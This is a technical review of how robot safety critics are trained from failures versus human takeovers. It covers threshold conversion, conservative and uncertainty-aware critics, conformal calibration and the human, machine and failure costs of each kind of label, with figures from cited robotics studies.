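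This method shows what happened with and without a takeover from nearly the same situation. Human takeovers completed the task in 88.8 per cent of attempts, so most of these failures were still recoverable. The method requires a way to return the robot to a recorded situation. One person did all the annotation and takeovers. Because every starting point comes from a run that failed, the data also can't show how many ordinary takeovers are unnecessary.

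### A remedy from medicine

Hospitals have a similar problem with scores that predict which patients will deteriorate. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) explains that if doctors always treat a group of high-risk patients in time, those patients never suffer the bad outcome. A score learned from their records then rates their symptoms as harmless. If doctors later rely on the score, they may leave such patients untreated. The same could happen if an engineer replaced a robot's supervisor with a failure critic trained on supervised runs.

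Dyagilev and Saria show the effect with an invented disease. Half of the patients tend to develop a fever and the other half a high white blood cell count, and either can kill them. Doctors may treat patients with severe readings, and treatment returns those patients to a mild state. The researchers trained logistic regression, an ordinary statistical model, to predict deaths under one treatment pattern and tested it under another. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

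| Treatment during training | Treatment during testing | Ordinary model | Ranking method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| Severe fever, with probability 0.3 | None | 0.769 | 0.973 |
| Severe fever, with probability 0.3 | High cell count, with probability 0.3 | 0.510 | 0.978 |

In the last row, the ordinary model had learned to underestimate the danger of fever because doctors had treated it. When doctors stopped treating fever and treated high cell counts instead, the model's predictions were no better than chance.

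The ranking method does not learn from deaths. It uses pairs of patient records for which an expert or a medical guideline has decided which patient was more ill. It then looks for a score g that minimises the sum of two averages:

- max(0, 1 − [g(sicker) − g(healthier)]), over the pairs
- λ · (change in g ÷ time elapsed)², over successive records of the same patient

The first term is zero when g scores the sicker patient at least 1 point higher. The second discourages sudden jumps in the score, and λ sets how strongly. The linear version also has a term that keeps the weights small.

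The method assumes that people can judge severity correctly whether or not treatment follows, and that severity changes gradually. The second assumption is reasonable for sepsis, which Dyagilev and Saria study in real patients, but less so for a gripper that can lose its hold in a fraction of a second. The test with the invented disease also favoured the method, because the researchers ordered the pairs by temperature and cell count, the two variables that determine whether a patient dies.

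An engineer could apply the same idea by asking people to compare pairs of moments from a robot's log and say which was closer to an accident. In the corridor, they would presumably rank cell 1 as the most dangerous and cell 3 as the least, regardless of how often the supervisor had taken over. But a ranking doesn't give the probability of a fall, so a critic that has to keep risk below a fixed limit would still need some outcomes from robots that nobody stopped.

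## How conservative each critic is

Here, a conservative critic is one that blocks many actions that would have been safe. Engineers may also use the word for a critic whose risk estimates are too high, or one that makes the robot do its task worse. The three meanings are easy to confuse because researchers often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

If an engineer doubles all of a critic's estimates and also doubles the threshold, the robot behaves exactly as before. A warehouse robot's critic may block hundreds of harmless actions near a staircase without affecting the robot's deliveries, which never go there. Another critic may block a single harmless action, driving through a certain doorway, and prevent every delivery because that doorway is the only way out of the loading bay.

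### Converting a threshold

In the corridor with the drop, the supervisor always takes over at cell 1. At a threshold of 0.3, the failure critic blocks only cell 1, while the takeover critic also blocks cell 2. If the engineer raises the takeover critic's threshold to 0.6, both critics block only cell 1.

The converted threshold is the old one divided by R, the chance that the robot would have failed without the takeover. In this corridor, R is 0.5. A risk discount of 0.9 would change the converted threshold to about 0.67, because a takeover happens one step before the fall and so is discounted less.

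This works only if R is the same everywhere. Suppose the robot also uses a second corridor, identical except that the supervisor has a poor view of the drop and takes over at cell 2 to be safe.

| Cells from the drop | Risk of falling, no supervisor | Takeover probability, clear view | Takeover probability, poor view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | never reached |

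A takeover threshold of 0.6 blocks cell 2 in the corridor with the poor view, although the risk of falling there is below 0.3. The engineer would have to raise the threshold to 1 to allow that cell. The robot could then also continue from cell 1 in the other corridor, where half of all robots fall. No single threshold works in both corridors, because the supervisor leaves a wider margin in the one with the poor view.

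A supervisor's inconsistency causes less trouble if it is the same everywhere. If the supervisor takes over at cell 2 half the time in both corridors, and otherwise at cell 1, the takeover probabilities are 0.375, 0.75 and 1, so a threshold of 0.8 blocks only cell 1. A single threshold can match the failure critic as long as every situation the engineer wants to block has a higher takeover probability than every situation they want to allow.

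### How the risk discount sets caution

A failure critic's threshold can be just as hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the risk discount γ. If failure is certain k steps from now, the critic's estimate is γᵏ, so with a lower γ the estimate crosses the threshold closer to the failure. The table shows this for the settings Thananjeyan and colleagues chose for model-free Recovery RL. The last two columns are calculated from the discount and the threshold.

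| Task | Discount γ | Threshold ε | Steps ahead at which a certain failure triggers recovery | Chance of failure on the next step that triggers recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 | above 38% |
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 | above 30% |
| Object Extraction | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 | above 33% |
| Object Extraction with moving arm | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 | above 41% |
| Surgical robot, from images | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 | above 9% |

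An inevitable collision triggers recovery only two steps ahead in the maze, compared with five in the navigation task, even though the maze's threshold is half as high and so looks stricter. Neither threshold is a limit on the actual probability of failure.

A higher discount factor gives earlier warnings but can spread risk too widely. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the pretrained critic's risk estimates across their navigation maps for several discount factors. As the discount factor rose, the estimates increased more gradually towards each obstacle, so the critic could detect danger sooner. At the highest value, the estimated risk spread so far across the map that safe and unsafe places were hard to tell apart.

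The staged data probably contributed to this. In Navigation 1, 455 of the 8,000 offline transitions contained violations, or about one in 18. If a collision follows 18 steps later, the critic's risk estimate is 0.83 with a discount of 0.99 and 0.02 with a discount of 0.8. With a high discount, the critic therefore gives a high risk estimate even at the start of a run that someone steered into a wall.

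Recovery RL also adds a little caution by training two copies of the critic and using the higher estimate. Suppose each copy is independently off by 0.1 and equally likely to be too high or too low. The higher estimate is then too high three times out of four, and its average error is +0.05.

### Deliberate overestimates

Some researchers raise the estimates much more on purpose. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, wanted a critic that errs on the side of caution when an agent tries unfamiliar actions. They train it to minimise

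α · (average Q for the policy's actions − average Q for the recorded actions, with the sign reversed) + ½ · (error in the recursion)²

With the sign reversed, the first part pushes the critic to assign high risk to actions the current policy would choose and low risk to actions already in the data. Both averages use recorded states. α sets the strength of the effect.

If the critic could store a separate estimate for every action, one update would give

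Q(s, a) = y + α · (π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1)

where y is the value from the recursion, π(a|s) is how often the policy chooses the action in that state, and β(a|s) is how often the data contain it there. Suppose α is 0.05, and the policy moves forward 90 per cent of the time but only 30 per cent of the recorded actions in that state are forward moves. The estimate for moving forward is then 0.10 too high. The estimate for moving back is about 0.04 too low, since the policy rarely moves back and the data often do. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the estimate is still too high by about 0.09.

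This caution can reinforce itself. The memory stores the action the agent executed, so an action that the policy keeps proposing but the critic keeps blocking stays rare in the data. According to the formula, that action's estimated risk then remains too high.

The agent chooses its actions by sampling up to 100 candidates from the policy and executing the one with the lowest estimated risk. It does so even if every candidate exceeds the threshold, so the threshold can't rule out a dangerous action when the policy offers nothing better. The threshold itself changes during training:

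ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − average failures per episode in the previous round)

Here χ is the probability of failure that the designer will tolerate. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and one failure in the last 100 episodes, ε is only 0.0002.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, each policy update satisfies

probability of failure ≤ χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · m / (1 − γ)²

The term ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average overestimate. The number δ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and m is the largest average change in risk, in any state, from following the new policy's choice of action. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 · m. Even if m is 0.001, the term is 1.4, so without an overestimate the bound would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. An overestimate of 0.014 would cancel the term, so the guarantee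 depends heavily on the overestimate.

In simulated tasks such as pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs without falling, this method cut the failure rate during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods. A stricter χ led to fewer failures but slower improvement in reward, so the main drawback of caution in these experiments was longer training.

### Caution in the right places

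An overestimate that covers the whole map can hide the differences between one action and another. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, try to concentrate the caution where the critic is uncertain and the estimated cost is high. Their Uncertain Safety Critic measures uncertainty by how much a training example would change the network's parameters. The weight on the cautious part of the training is

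log(1 + uncertainty) × 2 if the estimated cost is above average, or × 1 otherwise

After each update, the method also moves the critic's most uncertain estimates towards its more certain estimates for similar examples.

The table shows average reward and cost per episode with this critic, with an ordinary critic, and with the conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues. Cost can build up over an episode in these tasks, so the critics estimate total cost instead of a probability.

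| Task (cost limit) | Ordinary: reward, cost | Conservative: reward, cost | Uncertain: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car to goal, easier (1) | 6.60, 1.02 | 6.56, 1.03 | 6.55, 0.96 |
| Car to goal, harder (5) | 7.54, 5.65 | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.84, 5.05 |
| Car to button, easier (5) | 5.12, 5.96 | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.38, 6.01 |
| Car to button, harder (5) | 2.48, 4.04 | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.69, 6.32 |
| Robot arm reaching (5) | 1.98, 3.18 | −1.53, 3.91 | 3.92, 3.20 |
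| Running under a speed limit (0.1) | 3.19, 0.32 | 4.13, 2.71 | 3.76, 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues say that conservative critics reduce cost but also hurt performance. In the six tasks, however, the conservative critic never did both compared with the ordinary one. In the harder button task, it led to much more reward and more cost, as if it were the less cautious of the two. The results vary a lot, so some of these differences may be chance, but they are a reason not to infer a robot's behaviour from how its critic was trained.

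The Uncertain Safety Critic earned more reward than the conservative critic in four tasks and had lower costs in five. It still exceeded the cost limit in four tasks. Its headline reduction of about 40 per cent in violations is relative to an agent with no safety critic.

The researchers also compared each critic's map of the harder goal task with the true costs. The slope error was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for the uncertain one. However, the conservative critic most accurately captured the contrast between safe and unsafe places, with an error of 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary critic and 0.08 for the uncertain one. The better critic may therefore depend on the use, because a policy that learns by following the critic's slope needs an accurate slope, while a controller that only blocks actions above a threshold mainly needs an accurate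 contrast.

### Low estimates where nothing has failed

A failure critic can be too cautious in one part of the workspace and not cautious enough in another. If nothing has failed in a region, and no recorded path leads from there to a failure, an estimate of zero satisfies the recursion. If the robot has never visited that region, the estimate depends on how the network extrapolates from other places.

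Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy for a critic that underestimates unfamiliar hazards. If the critic gives such a hazard a risk of 0.01, the threshold must be below 0.01 to block it, and would then block most ordinary actions too. Bharadhwaj and colleagues still saw quite a few failures with χ set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

Deliberately overestimating risk only partly helps in unfamiliar situations. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method raises the estimated risk of untried actions in recorded states, so it has no direct effect in a room the robot has never entered. The refinement step in the Uncertain Safety Critic borrows estimates from similar examples, which may all be safe. Shithil and Liu's method hands over control whenever the critic is uncertain, which addresses the problem more directly but also stops the robot in harmless unfamiliar places.

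Human takeovers can provide training data on some hazards that have never caused a failure, because a person can recognise them in advance. If a supervisor stops the robot at the top of an unfamiliar staircase, a critic trained on takeovers can learn to rate the staircase as dangerous, while a critic trained on failures would need data from a fall.

### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

Even an accurate takeover critic can lead to a useless robot. Pronovost and colleagues show this with a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. A lander that learned only to avoid takeovers kept its chance of one low by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

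They explain the problem with geometry. Any policy can be described by how much of its time it spends on each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · [P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ · P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + …]

The rate of takeovers is then the sum of d(s, a) · φ(s, a) over all states and actions, where φ is the takeover rule. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its values of d, and the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The takeover rate is linear in these coordinates, so the policies with the fewest takeovers make up a whole face, a whole edge or a single corner.

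With one state and three actions, the polytope is a triangle. Suppose the lander can land gently, hover or dive, and each corner represents always taking one of these actions. If the supervisor stops only dives, every mix of landing and hovering along the edge between those two corners avoids takeovers, so takeovers alone give the lander no reason to prefer landing to hovering. If the supervisor also stops the lander for hovering, the lander avoids takeovers only at the corner where it always lands gently.

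Pronovost and colleagues call takeovers informative if all the policies on the face do the task about equally well. They measure this by the largest difference in true reward between any two of these policies. The difference will often be large if the supervisor reacts only to danger, because many safe policies make no progress on the task. If the supervisor also reacts to slow progress, takeovers become a better guide to the task but a less accurate measure of danger.

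Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, for example from imitating demonstrations. It maximises the discounted sum of

−φ(s, a) − ω · D(π, π₀)

where D measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the prior policy, and ω is small. Among the policies that avoid takeovers, RIFT therefore prefers those closest to the prior one. The researchers prove that, in an idealised setting with every possible policy available, the takeover rate is never higher than the prior policy's. This guarantee covers takeovers and not success at the task.

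The experiments compared RIFT with RLIF, which learns from takeovers alone. In one set of tests, the lander's supervisor reacted a fixed number of steps late.

| Delay in steps | Successful landings, RLIF | Successful landings, RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

Random mistakes by the supervisor hurt RIFT less when they were missed takeovers than when they were unnecessary ones. When the supervisor missed 99 per cent of the steps that called for a takeover, RIFT still succeeded in 95 per cent of landings and RLIF in 20 per cent. A missed takeover weakens the average penalty but leaves the rest of the run intact, whereas an unnecessary one ends the run, so the lander learns nothing about what would have come next. When unnecessary takeovers interrupted about 90 per cent of otherwise successful runs, RIFT's success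 rate was 91 per cent. When they interrupted 99 per cent, it fell to 61 per cent, about the same as RLIF's 59.

Much of this robustness comes from the prior policy. Pronovost and colleagues checked this by training a prior policy only on the takeover signal, so it had no other information about the task. That policy succeeded in almost half of its landings, and RIFT hardly improved it. RIFT also can't protect the robot from hazards that the supervisor ignores. When takeovers depended only on the lander's horizontal motion, some RIFT landers crashed into the ground.

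In another test, an overly strict supervisor slowed the landing but did not prevent it. The supervisor objected to descent speeds that even an expert pilot used, so the lander learned to approach more slowly than in any demonstration and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

How training treats the end of a run also affects caution. An emergency stop ends the run, but the researchers include the estimated value of the next state in the training target, as if the run had continued. They do this because when they assumed no further reward was possible after a stop, the lander avoided takeovers so strongly that it no longer landed successfully, even with the takeover penalty set to zero.

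The researchers used programs as the supervisors in all these experiments because it is hard to control how people intervene. Most of the programs compared the lander's action with that of an optimal policy and stepped in if the difference was too large. The delays were constant within each test, whereas a person's reaction time varies from one takeover to the next.

### Which blocked actions cost performance

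The performance lost to blocking depends on whether the blocked actions are ones that a good policy would need. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, turn this into a guarantee for their algorithm, SAILR. It uses a backup policy, which takes control when the agent proposes an action that adds too much risk:

block action a if Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup) > η

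Q(s, a) is the estimated risk of taking the action and then following the backup policy. Q(s, backup) is the risk of handing over control immediately, and η is the threshold.

Most of the critics described so far compare Q(s, a) itself with a threshold. This can be needlessly strict when the backup policy is hardly safer than the proposed action. Suppose a robot on ice will fall with probability 0.40 if the backup policy takes over now and 0.42 if the robot takes its own action first. A threshold of 0.3 blocks the action, although the alternative is almost as dangerous. SAILR with η = 0.05 allows it, because the action adds only 0.02 to the probability of falling.

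During training, the agent treats each blocked action as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1. It therefore learns to avoid actions that would be blocked, and can later run without the backup policy. Wagener and colleagues prove that the resulting policy satisfies

V\* − V ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + e

V\* is the return of the best policy that meets the safety limit, and V is the return of the learned policy. P is the discounted probability that the best policy would propose a blocked action at some point. The last term, e, is how far the learning algorithm falls short of the optimum in the training problem.

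Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99. If the system would interrupt the best policy with probability 0.03, blocking lowers the return by at most 6 points. The bound is useless if that probability is 0.5 or more. It doesn't depend on the number of blocked actions, which is why the critic that blocks a doorway can be ruinous even when the one that blocks a whole staircase is harmless.

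The same analysis shows why accurate or pessimistic risk estimates still matter. In the basic case, the learned policy is at most e more likely to fail than the backup policy. If the estimates can be too low by up to σ at each step, or if the threshold η is above zero, the limit on the risk rises by as much as (σ + η)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an η of 0.05 can add 5 to this limit. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the guarantee is meaningful only for very small thresholds.

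The safety guarantee doesn't carry over directly to human takeovers, because it requires a backup policy with known properties and an estimate of its risk. But Wagener and colleagues note that any intervention-based method loses performance if the interventions keep the robot away from places where the best policy earns high rewards. A supervisor who takes over too readily therefore reduces performance most on the route the robot should take. To estimate how much performance a takeover critic would sacrifice, an engineer could run a good policy in simulation and count how often the critic would interrupt it.

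### What calibration can guarantee

An engineer can also choose a warning threshold directly from recorded stops, with a guarantee on how many future problems it will miss. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches repeated runs of a robot, often in simulation, and stops each run that becomes unsafe. The system stores the state at each stop and raises an alarm when the robot comes within a distance r of any stored state. This method needs no recursion or probability estimates.

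Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing r. Suppose the person has stopped N runs and the engineer will accept a miss rate of ε. The calculation goes as follows:

1. For each stored state, find the distance to its nearest neighbour among the other stored states.
2. Sort these N distances from smallest to largest.
3. Set r to the distance in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 25 stopped runs and a miss rate of 10 per cent, r is the 24th smallest distance. The method works because a new unsafe state from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the old ones. With 25 stopped runs, the lowest miss rate that a finite distance can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4 per cent. To guarantee a lower rate, the system would have to raise an alarm everywhere.

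The system is guaranteed to miss, on average, at most a fraction ε of the future runs the person would have stopped, but the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. Suppose 50 of the next 1,000 runs are unsafe and ε is 0.1. The system should catch at least 45 of them on average, but it could raise false alarms in anywhere from none to all of the 950 safe runs. The number of false alarms depends on how well the chosen distance separates safe states from unsafe ones.

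The guarantee also requires the new runs to come from the same policy, with starting conditions drawn in the same way. Feldman and colleagues use the alarm to switch a quadcopter to a backup controller, and report better safety in 30 flights across six navigation tasks. But the original guarantee no longer directly applies once the backup controller changes where the quadcopter goes.

Calibration doesn't remove the supervisor's caution either. The supervisor may stop a run as soon as a collision seems imminent, and the alarm region reflects that judgement. In the corridor, a supervisor who always stops the robot at cell 1 produces an alarm there, and the same is true of cell 2. Each alarm has a miss rate of zero by its own supervisor's standard, but the one at cell 2 stops more robots that were in no danger of falling.

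## What each kind of label costs to collect

Sample efficiency measures how little data a method needs to reach a given result. The data for a safety critic have three separate costs:

- failures suffered, such as collisions and broken parts
- hours of human attention, including time spent watching a robot that does nothing wrong
- steps of machine time, when the robot is not available for other work

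Labels from one source can take little to collect when measured in one of these units and a lot when measured in another, so the ranking of the two critics can depend on the unit.

### When failures are rare

Suppose an unsupervised robot would fail once in 10,000 one-minute episodes. A supervisor takes over once in 200 episodes and prevents every failure. An engineer wants 100 positive labels, meaning examples of the bad event.

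| Source of the 100 labels | Episodes | Failures suffered | Hours of attention | Hours of machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in ordinary running | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0 | 16,667 |
| Takeovers | 20,000 | 0 | 333 | 333 |
| Staged failures | 100 | 100 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Takeovers require no failures, ordinary running requires no human attention, and staging takes the least machine time. The figure of zero hours of attention for ordinary running assumes that the robot detects its own failures and that nobody has to repair it. Staged failures also need some safe runs alongside them, as explained earlier, so staging takes more machine time than the table shows.

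The labels also differ in how much they reveal about failure. In this example, only one takeover in 50 prevents a failure. To measure this fraction directly, the supervisor would have to note each moment when a takeover seemed necessary and then let the robot continue. Observing ten failures would still take 100,000 episodes, as many as with no supervisor, plus 1,667 hours of watching. Those 10 failures would come from 500 noted moments, a rate of 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 3.6 per cent.

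Simulating the continuation avoids the real failures, but one simulation per takeover doesn't reduce the number of real episodes, because the engineer still needs 500 takeovers to see about ten failures. Simulating five continuations of each takeover, with small random changes, would reduce the number of real episodes to 20,000, because 100 takeovers would then give about ten failures. But continuations from the same takeover resemble each other, so the estimate would be less certain than one from 500 separate takeovers.

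### The failure data behind Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues report the size of each offline set used to train their failure critics and how many of its transitions contain a violation.

| Task | Transitions | Violating transitions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze, from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
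| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object Extraction with moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Surgical robot, from images | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

In simulation, these violations took only computing time. On the surgical robot, if each violating transition was a separate collision, the arm touched an obstacle 649 times before it began to learn the task. This was acceptable because the researchers chose printed plastic obstacles and controlled how the arm approached them. In another experiment on the robot, the arm had to avoid an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace. The critic trained on 10,000 transitions, and entering the zone broke nothing. Failure labels can therefore be collected with almost no damage if the designer can replace the real hazard with a harmless one. Making that replacement is easier for a fixed obstacle than for a person who might walk past.

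The critic may also need far fewer failures than the table suggests. When the researchers reduced the offline data for Object Extraction, Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000 transitions, and its performance fell significantly only with fewer. If the smaller set had the same share of violations as the full one, it contained about 18 violations. The researchers report this test for only one task, and the critic kept learning from new experience, including failures during task training. Toppling a block is also a fairly uniform kind of failure, and a robot that can fail in many unrelated ways would presumably need examples of each.

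Staging failures takes little attention once the controllers that steer the robot into them exist, but engineers had to tune the controller for the object tasks by hand. Counts of transitions don't include that time.

### Learning to drive from takeovers

The dataset for LaND, the sidewalk robot of Kahn and colleagues, covers 17.4 km of sidewalk and 6 hours of driving. The robot saved a data point every half metre, for a total of 34,800. Of these, 1,926 were disengagements, when a person switched off the autonomy. This 5.5 per cent share is close to the share of violations in Navigation 1. The person took over if the robot hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do so. They then put the robot back on the sidewalk and switched the autonomy on again.

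Inside the predictor, an image network summarises one camera picture. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, then works through the planned steering commands and gives a probability of disengagement after each. Training uses the cross-entropy loss. To drive, the robot compares thousands of candidate sequences and looks for the one with the lowest value of

sum over future steps of [probability of disengagement + α · (steering command − goal direction)²]

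The robot then executes the first command and plans again. The tests had no junctions, so the researchers set α to 0, and the robot tried only to avoid disengagements.

Because takeovers are a small part of the data, Kahn and colleagues fill half of each training batch with sequences that end in a disengagement and half with sequences that don't. If a sequence reaches a disengagement early, they extend it with random commands and further disengagement labels, assuming that no later action by the robot would turn the autonomy back on. Without this extension, few training images would come from just before a takeover.

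Balancing makes better use of scarce labels but inflates the predicted probability of a takeover. If one recorded sequence in ten ends in a takeover, a network trained on balanced data gives a probability of 0.5 in a situation where the true figure is 0.1. This does no harm in LaND, which only compares plans, but a critic that blocks actions above a fixed risk threshold would need a correction.

On 2.3 km of new sidewalk, the robot drove 87.5 metres on average before a disengagement. A robot that imitated the recorded driving managed 13.4 metres. A third method, which is close to a takeover critic with the recursion, learned a value function from a reward of −1 for each disengagement. It managed only 2.0 metres. All three methods used the same dataset, so the number of labels alone is a poor guide to what a robot will learn from them. The third method also compressed the images separately,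 and the researchers could not reproduce its original conditions exactly, so the comparison doesn't show that the recursion caused its poor result.

Kahn and colleagues argue that their labels cost nothing extra because a company testing a robot in public already pays somebody to watch it. That is fair for a robot still in testing, but if the robot could otherwise run alone, all six hours of monitoring count as a cost. The researchers themselves describe constant monitoring as tedious and costly. The number of actual failures is unknown because the dataset doesn't separate takeovers before a collision from those after one.

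Takeover labels also take longer to collect as the robot improves. The dataset has a disengagement about every 9 metres, partly because the weaker methods also collected some of the data. At 87.5 metres per disengagement, collecting another 1,926 would take about 169 km, or 58 hours at the same average pace. Failures in ordinary running take longer to collect for the same reason. The effort needed to stage failures doesn't depend on how good the robot's policy is, although staged failures may become less relevant to the policy as it improves.

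A few new labels can still help. In another test, the robot averaged 101.2 metres per disengagement over 1.3 km of unfamiliar sidewalk, which implies about 13 disengagements. After further training on that data, it averaged 218.3 metres per disengagement on the same route. Because the robot had already trained on data from this route, the result doesn't show how much the new labels would help elsewhere.

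### The same kind of predictor with sensor labels

*BADGR* (2020), an earlier navigation system by the same three researchers, used the robot's own sensors to label events such as collisions. Its predictor has the same form as LaND's but predicts these events instead of disengagements. The robot could gather data without anyone watching, so a label required machine time and a collision but very little human attention.

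It is tempting to treat the two systems as a comparison of failure labels with takeover labels, but they differ in other ways:

- BADGR's robot collected its data by itself, while a person corrected LaND's robot after every disengagement.
- BADGR drove off-road as well as in built-up areas, and LaND kept to sidewalks.
- BADGR's labels also covered the roughness of the ground, while LaND predicted only whether the autonomy would be on or off.

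The choice of label also affects which dangers a robot can learn about. A collision sensor registers a parked bicycle but not the edge of a quiet street, because driving into the street usually involves no impact. LaND's supervisor could label both. To detect street entry from sensors, an engineer would need an accurate map or a network that recognises streets, and somebody would have to label that network's data. Kahn and colleagues note that methods like BADGR assume that serious failures during training are acceptable. That may be reasonable for a small robot in a field, but not for one among pedestrians.

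### Asking for help only when needed

Most of the attention behind a takeover label goes into watching. One way to save it is to let the robot decide when it needs a person. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, trained a network to predict when an expert would step in. Their method, AIM, works as follows:

1. The expert watches the first two runs and corrects the robot when necessary.
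2. The network learns a score of −1 for each of the expert's actions and +1 for the robot's own action in the same state if the two differ by more than a set amount.
3. A recursion spreads these scores to earlier states, so that a high score can warn of a mistake before it happens.
4. From then on, the robot asks for help when the score of its action is above the 95th percentile of scores for its own recorded states.
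5. The expert hands back control when the two would act almost alike.

As the robot learns to act like the expert, fewer of its actions score +1 and it asks less often. The recursion seems to matter, since the success rate fell from 82 to 57 per cent without it.

The researchers compared methods in a driving simulator, limiting the expert to 2,000 steps of watching or driving. In HG-DAgger and the proxy value method of Peng and colleagues, the expert watches throughout and decides when to take over. Thrifty-DAgger signals for help when the robot's uncertainty is high.

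| Method | Steps the expert drove | All robot steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| Proxy value method | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

For the same amount of expert time, AIM produced a much better driver. But it used nearly four times as many robot steps as the methods with constant supervision, and the expert drove for almost five times as many steps as with the proxy value method. AIM therefore looks efficient if the expert's time is scarce, but much less so if the constraint is machine time or the effort of driving.

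The experts in this study were trained neural networks, which need no time to look up from other work and understand what is happening. A person does need that time, so someone who must respond at once to a request can't really stop paying attention. Since nobody watches between requests, any danger that the score misses becomes a real failure. Such failures are harmless in a simulator, but on a road, saving those hours of attention could lead to some collisions.

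### Automating the takeover

A different approach is to let software do the correcting as well. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, published in June, trained a module that monitors a robot arm's progress and takes over when progress stalls. It estimates the value V of each state, from 0 at the start of a task to nearly 1 at completion, and calculates

R = (1 − V) · Σ 0.9ⁱ · (0.005 − progress i steps ago)

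Progress is the change in V over one step, and the sum covers the last eight steps. R is positive if V has recently risen by less than 0.005 per step on average, and the factor 1 − V reduces R near the end of the task. When the module detects a stall, it looks up a similar situation in a memory of earlier runs, picks a better state that the robot later reached, and steers the robot towards it.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) followed in October with a system that learns during training which of three controllers to use: the robot's own policy, a controller that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, or a program that carries out the task from estimated object positions. The system periodically runs the robot without assistance to measure how much help it still needs. Both studies used the same type of robot arm and five tasks each. Both also build on HIL-SERL, which relies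 on an operator for all corrections.

| Study | Method | Steps under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | HIL-SERL | 34.3% | 81% |
| June | HIL-SERL with a failure predictor | 24.6% | 77% |
| June | UniIntervene | 14.6% | 88% |
| October | HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 84% |
| October | AutoSERL, which learns from one demonstration | 14.3% | 74% |
| October | UniIntervene | 18.8% | 84% |
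| October | UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 90% |

UniIntervene++ reduced human control by about 95 per cent compared with the best alternative, a larger reduction than Yin and colleagues achieved with their robot hand. Training took 18,000 to 82,000 robot steps, or 29 to 131 minutes. In the longest run, in which the arm learned to move a ring, the operator controlled 0.3 per cent of the steps, or about 24 seconds.

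These figures include the time the operator spent controlling the arm but not the time spent watching it. The operator remained responsible for stopping the arm in an emergency, so that run may have required closer to 131 minutes of attention than 24 seconds. During training, the robot had assistance for 56 per cent of its steps on average, almost all of it from software that somebody had to write. When Lin and colleagues removed the task program and allowed no human corrections, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks they tested. UniIntervene also needs data from earlier runs, including some with human takeovers, to build its value estimates and memory before training starts.

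The share of steps under human control also depends on how the operator behaves. Both studies used HIL-SERL on three tasks with the same names (inserting a tube, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel), but the operator controlled 30 to 50 per cent of steps in the June study and 40 to 77 per cent in the October study. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between the two.

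Deng and colleagues argue that slow, unproductive exploration takes more of the operator's effort than dangerous behaviour does. If they are right, automation mainly removes takeovers for stalled progress, which a safety critic should usually ignore. The remaining takeovers would be better evidence of danger, but a critic would have far fewer of them to learn from.

### Cheap takeovers without the waiting

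The corrections themselves can take little time. In *FailPoint-X*, a person took over a simulated robot from saved moments around each recorded failure. The 2,823 attempts took 14.0 logged hours of active control, or about 18 seconds each. Annotation took another 5.4 hours, or about half a minute for each of the 629 failures in the dataset. Control and annotation together took 29 seconds per accepted recovery. By contrast, in the example with one takeover in 200 episodes, the supervisor watched for 200 minutes per takeover.

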